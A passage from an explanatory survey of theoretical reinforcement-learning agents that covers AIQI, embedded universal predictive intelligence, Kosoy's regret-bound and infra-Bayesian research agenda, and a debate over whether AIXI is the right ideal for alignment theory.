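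The guarantee is asymptotic. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four actions, the proof applies once the error in the agent's predictions about its own future is below about $10^{-1800}$, and it gives no bound on how long this will take. The random exploration also does not avoid dangerous actions. If one of the four actions is always fatal, the agent will take it by chance after an average of about 40,000 cycles. The theorem still holds in this case, because no choice of actions can improve the outcome once the agent is dead.

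Kim and Lee show that AIQI also lacks a guarantee that AIXI has when learning from a record of someone else's behaviour. If the class of environments has a policy that becomes optimal on such records, AIXI becomes optimal too, but AIQI may not. For example, suppose each episode requires several actions. Choosing action 1 every time earns a reward of 1, starting with action 1 and then deviating earns nothing, and any other start earns 0.3. In the record, the other player keeps choosing action 1 in only 15% of the episodes that begin with it. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 is worth 0.15 on average, so it prefers a different start. An agent with a model of the environment can learn the rule from the same record and plan to choose action 1 every time.

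AIQI also needs a grain of truth, because its reward totals depend on its own policy. With a reflective oracle, its predictors can include the correct one. AIQI-CTW uses context trees instead and has no such guarantee.

### Similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops self-prediction for groups of agents. Each agent has hypotheses about whole universes, and each hypothesis generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. As with joint AIXI, the agent's own choices become evidence about the rest of the world.

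This has the largest effect when agents resemble one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that treats the other player's choice as fixed will defect. If it instead believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability $q$, its expected reward is $3q$ for cooperating and $5-4q$ for defecting. Cooperation is better if $q$ is above 5/7, and two copies of the same program would have good reason to expect that it is.

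A prior that favours short programs makes such beliefs natural. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing the agents in a universe with two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, but in a universe with two copies it takes only slightly more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of prior always implies some shared information between an agent's policy and its environment.

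They also prove that if the agents' model classes contain the true universe, the agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs must be right about what actually happens but can be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Decision theorists also disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about another's. The construction with all computable universes again relies on reflective oracles, so no ordinary program can reach the ideal it describes for groups of agents.

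### Starting from regret bounds

Kosoy also starts from AIXI, but she wants a single theory to cover both the guarantees and the limits on computation. Her preferred guarantee is a bound on regret, which is the reward an agent has lost so far compared with the best policy for its environment. If regret is at most $10\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ cycles, the average loss is at most 0.1 per cycle after 10,000 cycles and 0.01 after a million. We can use such a bound to work out how long learning takes, which we can't do with an asymptotic theorem.

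AIXI has no regret bound, because its model class contains traps. Kosoy shows that excluding traps is not enough, because an environment with low Kolmogorov complexity can still be hard to learn. Suppose an agent must enter a 40-bit password, can try again after each failure, and earns a reward only after getting it right. The password adds only about 40 bits to the description of the environment, and entering it takes 40 steps, but the agent needs about 550 billion attempts on average to find it. No bound that grows only polynomially with the length of the description and the number of steps between states can hold for this environment.

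Feasible algorithms with near-optimal performance exist for some classes, such as Markov decision processes with few states. Realistic models have too many states for these algorithms, since 100 objects with 10 possible states each have $10^{100}$ combinations. Kosoy is looking for a "frugal" prior, which would be rich enough to describe the world but would give every hypothesis a structure that an algorithm can exploit. One candidate language builds large models from parts that don't interact and from processes that run on different timescales. An algorithm can find the best policy for such a model in time polynomial in the length of the model's description. Kosoy presents this and several other languages as starting points and does not claim to have found the right one.

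A feasible agent can only consider models that it can simulate, so the real world will usually be outside its model class. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped to develop, replaces each hypothesis with a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis can then describe the part of the world that the agent understands and leave the rest unspecified. Suppose going left brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, while going right brings the same reward with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 that depends on something too complex to model. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.6 and 0.5, and goes left. Its expected reward is 0.6 in every environment that fits the description, including uncomputable ones.

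Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but its theorem requires one of its models to be exactly right. An infra-Bayesian agent only needs one of its sets to contain the truth, and its regret is measured against the best reward that this set guarantees. The guarantee can be weak. In the example, the agent still goes left even if going right would actually give a reward of 0.9. If a set is so broad that every action might lead to disaster, all actions have the same worst case and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

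Another approach keeps ordinary hypotheses but charges for their inaccuracy. It aims for a bound of the form

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \le o(T) + T \cdot \min_{\nu} d(\nu, \mu)$$

where $o(T)$ is a term that grows more slowly than $T$, and $d$ is a suitable measure of the distance between a model $\nu$ and the true environment $\mu$. If the best model is at a distance of 0.01, the agent may lose up to 0.01 per cycle forever. Kosoy cites one result of this form for agents without a model of the environment, and notes that infra-Bayesian hypotheses can also express this goal. But she says that most of the agenda's work is still to be done, and that she does not know whether it will be finished in time to help with alignment.

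### Is AIXI the right ideal?

Wyeth thinks many criticisms of AIXI are roughly correct but too informal to be useful. If AIXI models superintelligence well in some settings but not others, working out exactly where it fails could reveal what makes alignment hard. He compares this to how complexity theorists turn obstacles into theorems. He thinks it is too soon to predict how real agents will cope with limited computation, and he doubts that the details will be essential to understanding early superintelligent systems.

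Kosoy agrees that AIXI is useful as a toy model of how a preference for simplicity interacts with learning and planning. But she disagrees with leaving computation for later, because she considers the ability to work with limited computation a fundamental aspect of intelligence. If a theory leaves out such an aspect, she argues, an AI system either lacks it and is probably too weak to protect people from other AI systems, or has it for reasons nobody understands and is probably misaligned.

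Existing results give some support to both approaches. Leike and Hutter discovered the dogmatic prior by studying an uncomputable agent, and the same failure affects computable agents that plan with a bad prior. But the strongest guarantees for agents with AIXI's range all depend on limits that no running program reaches, and in the password game a simple hypothesis can take billions of attempts to learn. Some people doubt that either approach should have priority. One reader of Kosoy's overview thinks AIXI-based safety research is overrated compared with plans to automate alignment research, while another suggests that automated researchers would need problems like Kosoy's to work on.

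A transfer theorem for a broad family of approximations would be strong evidence for Wyeth's view, especially if it showed how quickly a safety property improves with more computation. Wyeth would also like a proof that direct approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves, and an account of the smallest changes that would let them. Such a result would show that we can learn something important about bounded agents from the ideal.

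He would have reason to reconsider if two approximations approached AIXI's value equally fast but only one was safe, because we could not then work out which to build by studying AIXI alone. Kosoy's programme would gain most from a prior that covers realistic environments and has both a regret bound and a polynomial-time algorithm. A proof that no such prior exists would remove the programme's main advantage over AIXI.
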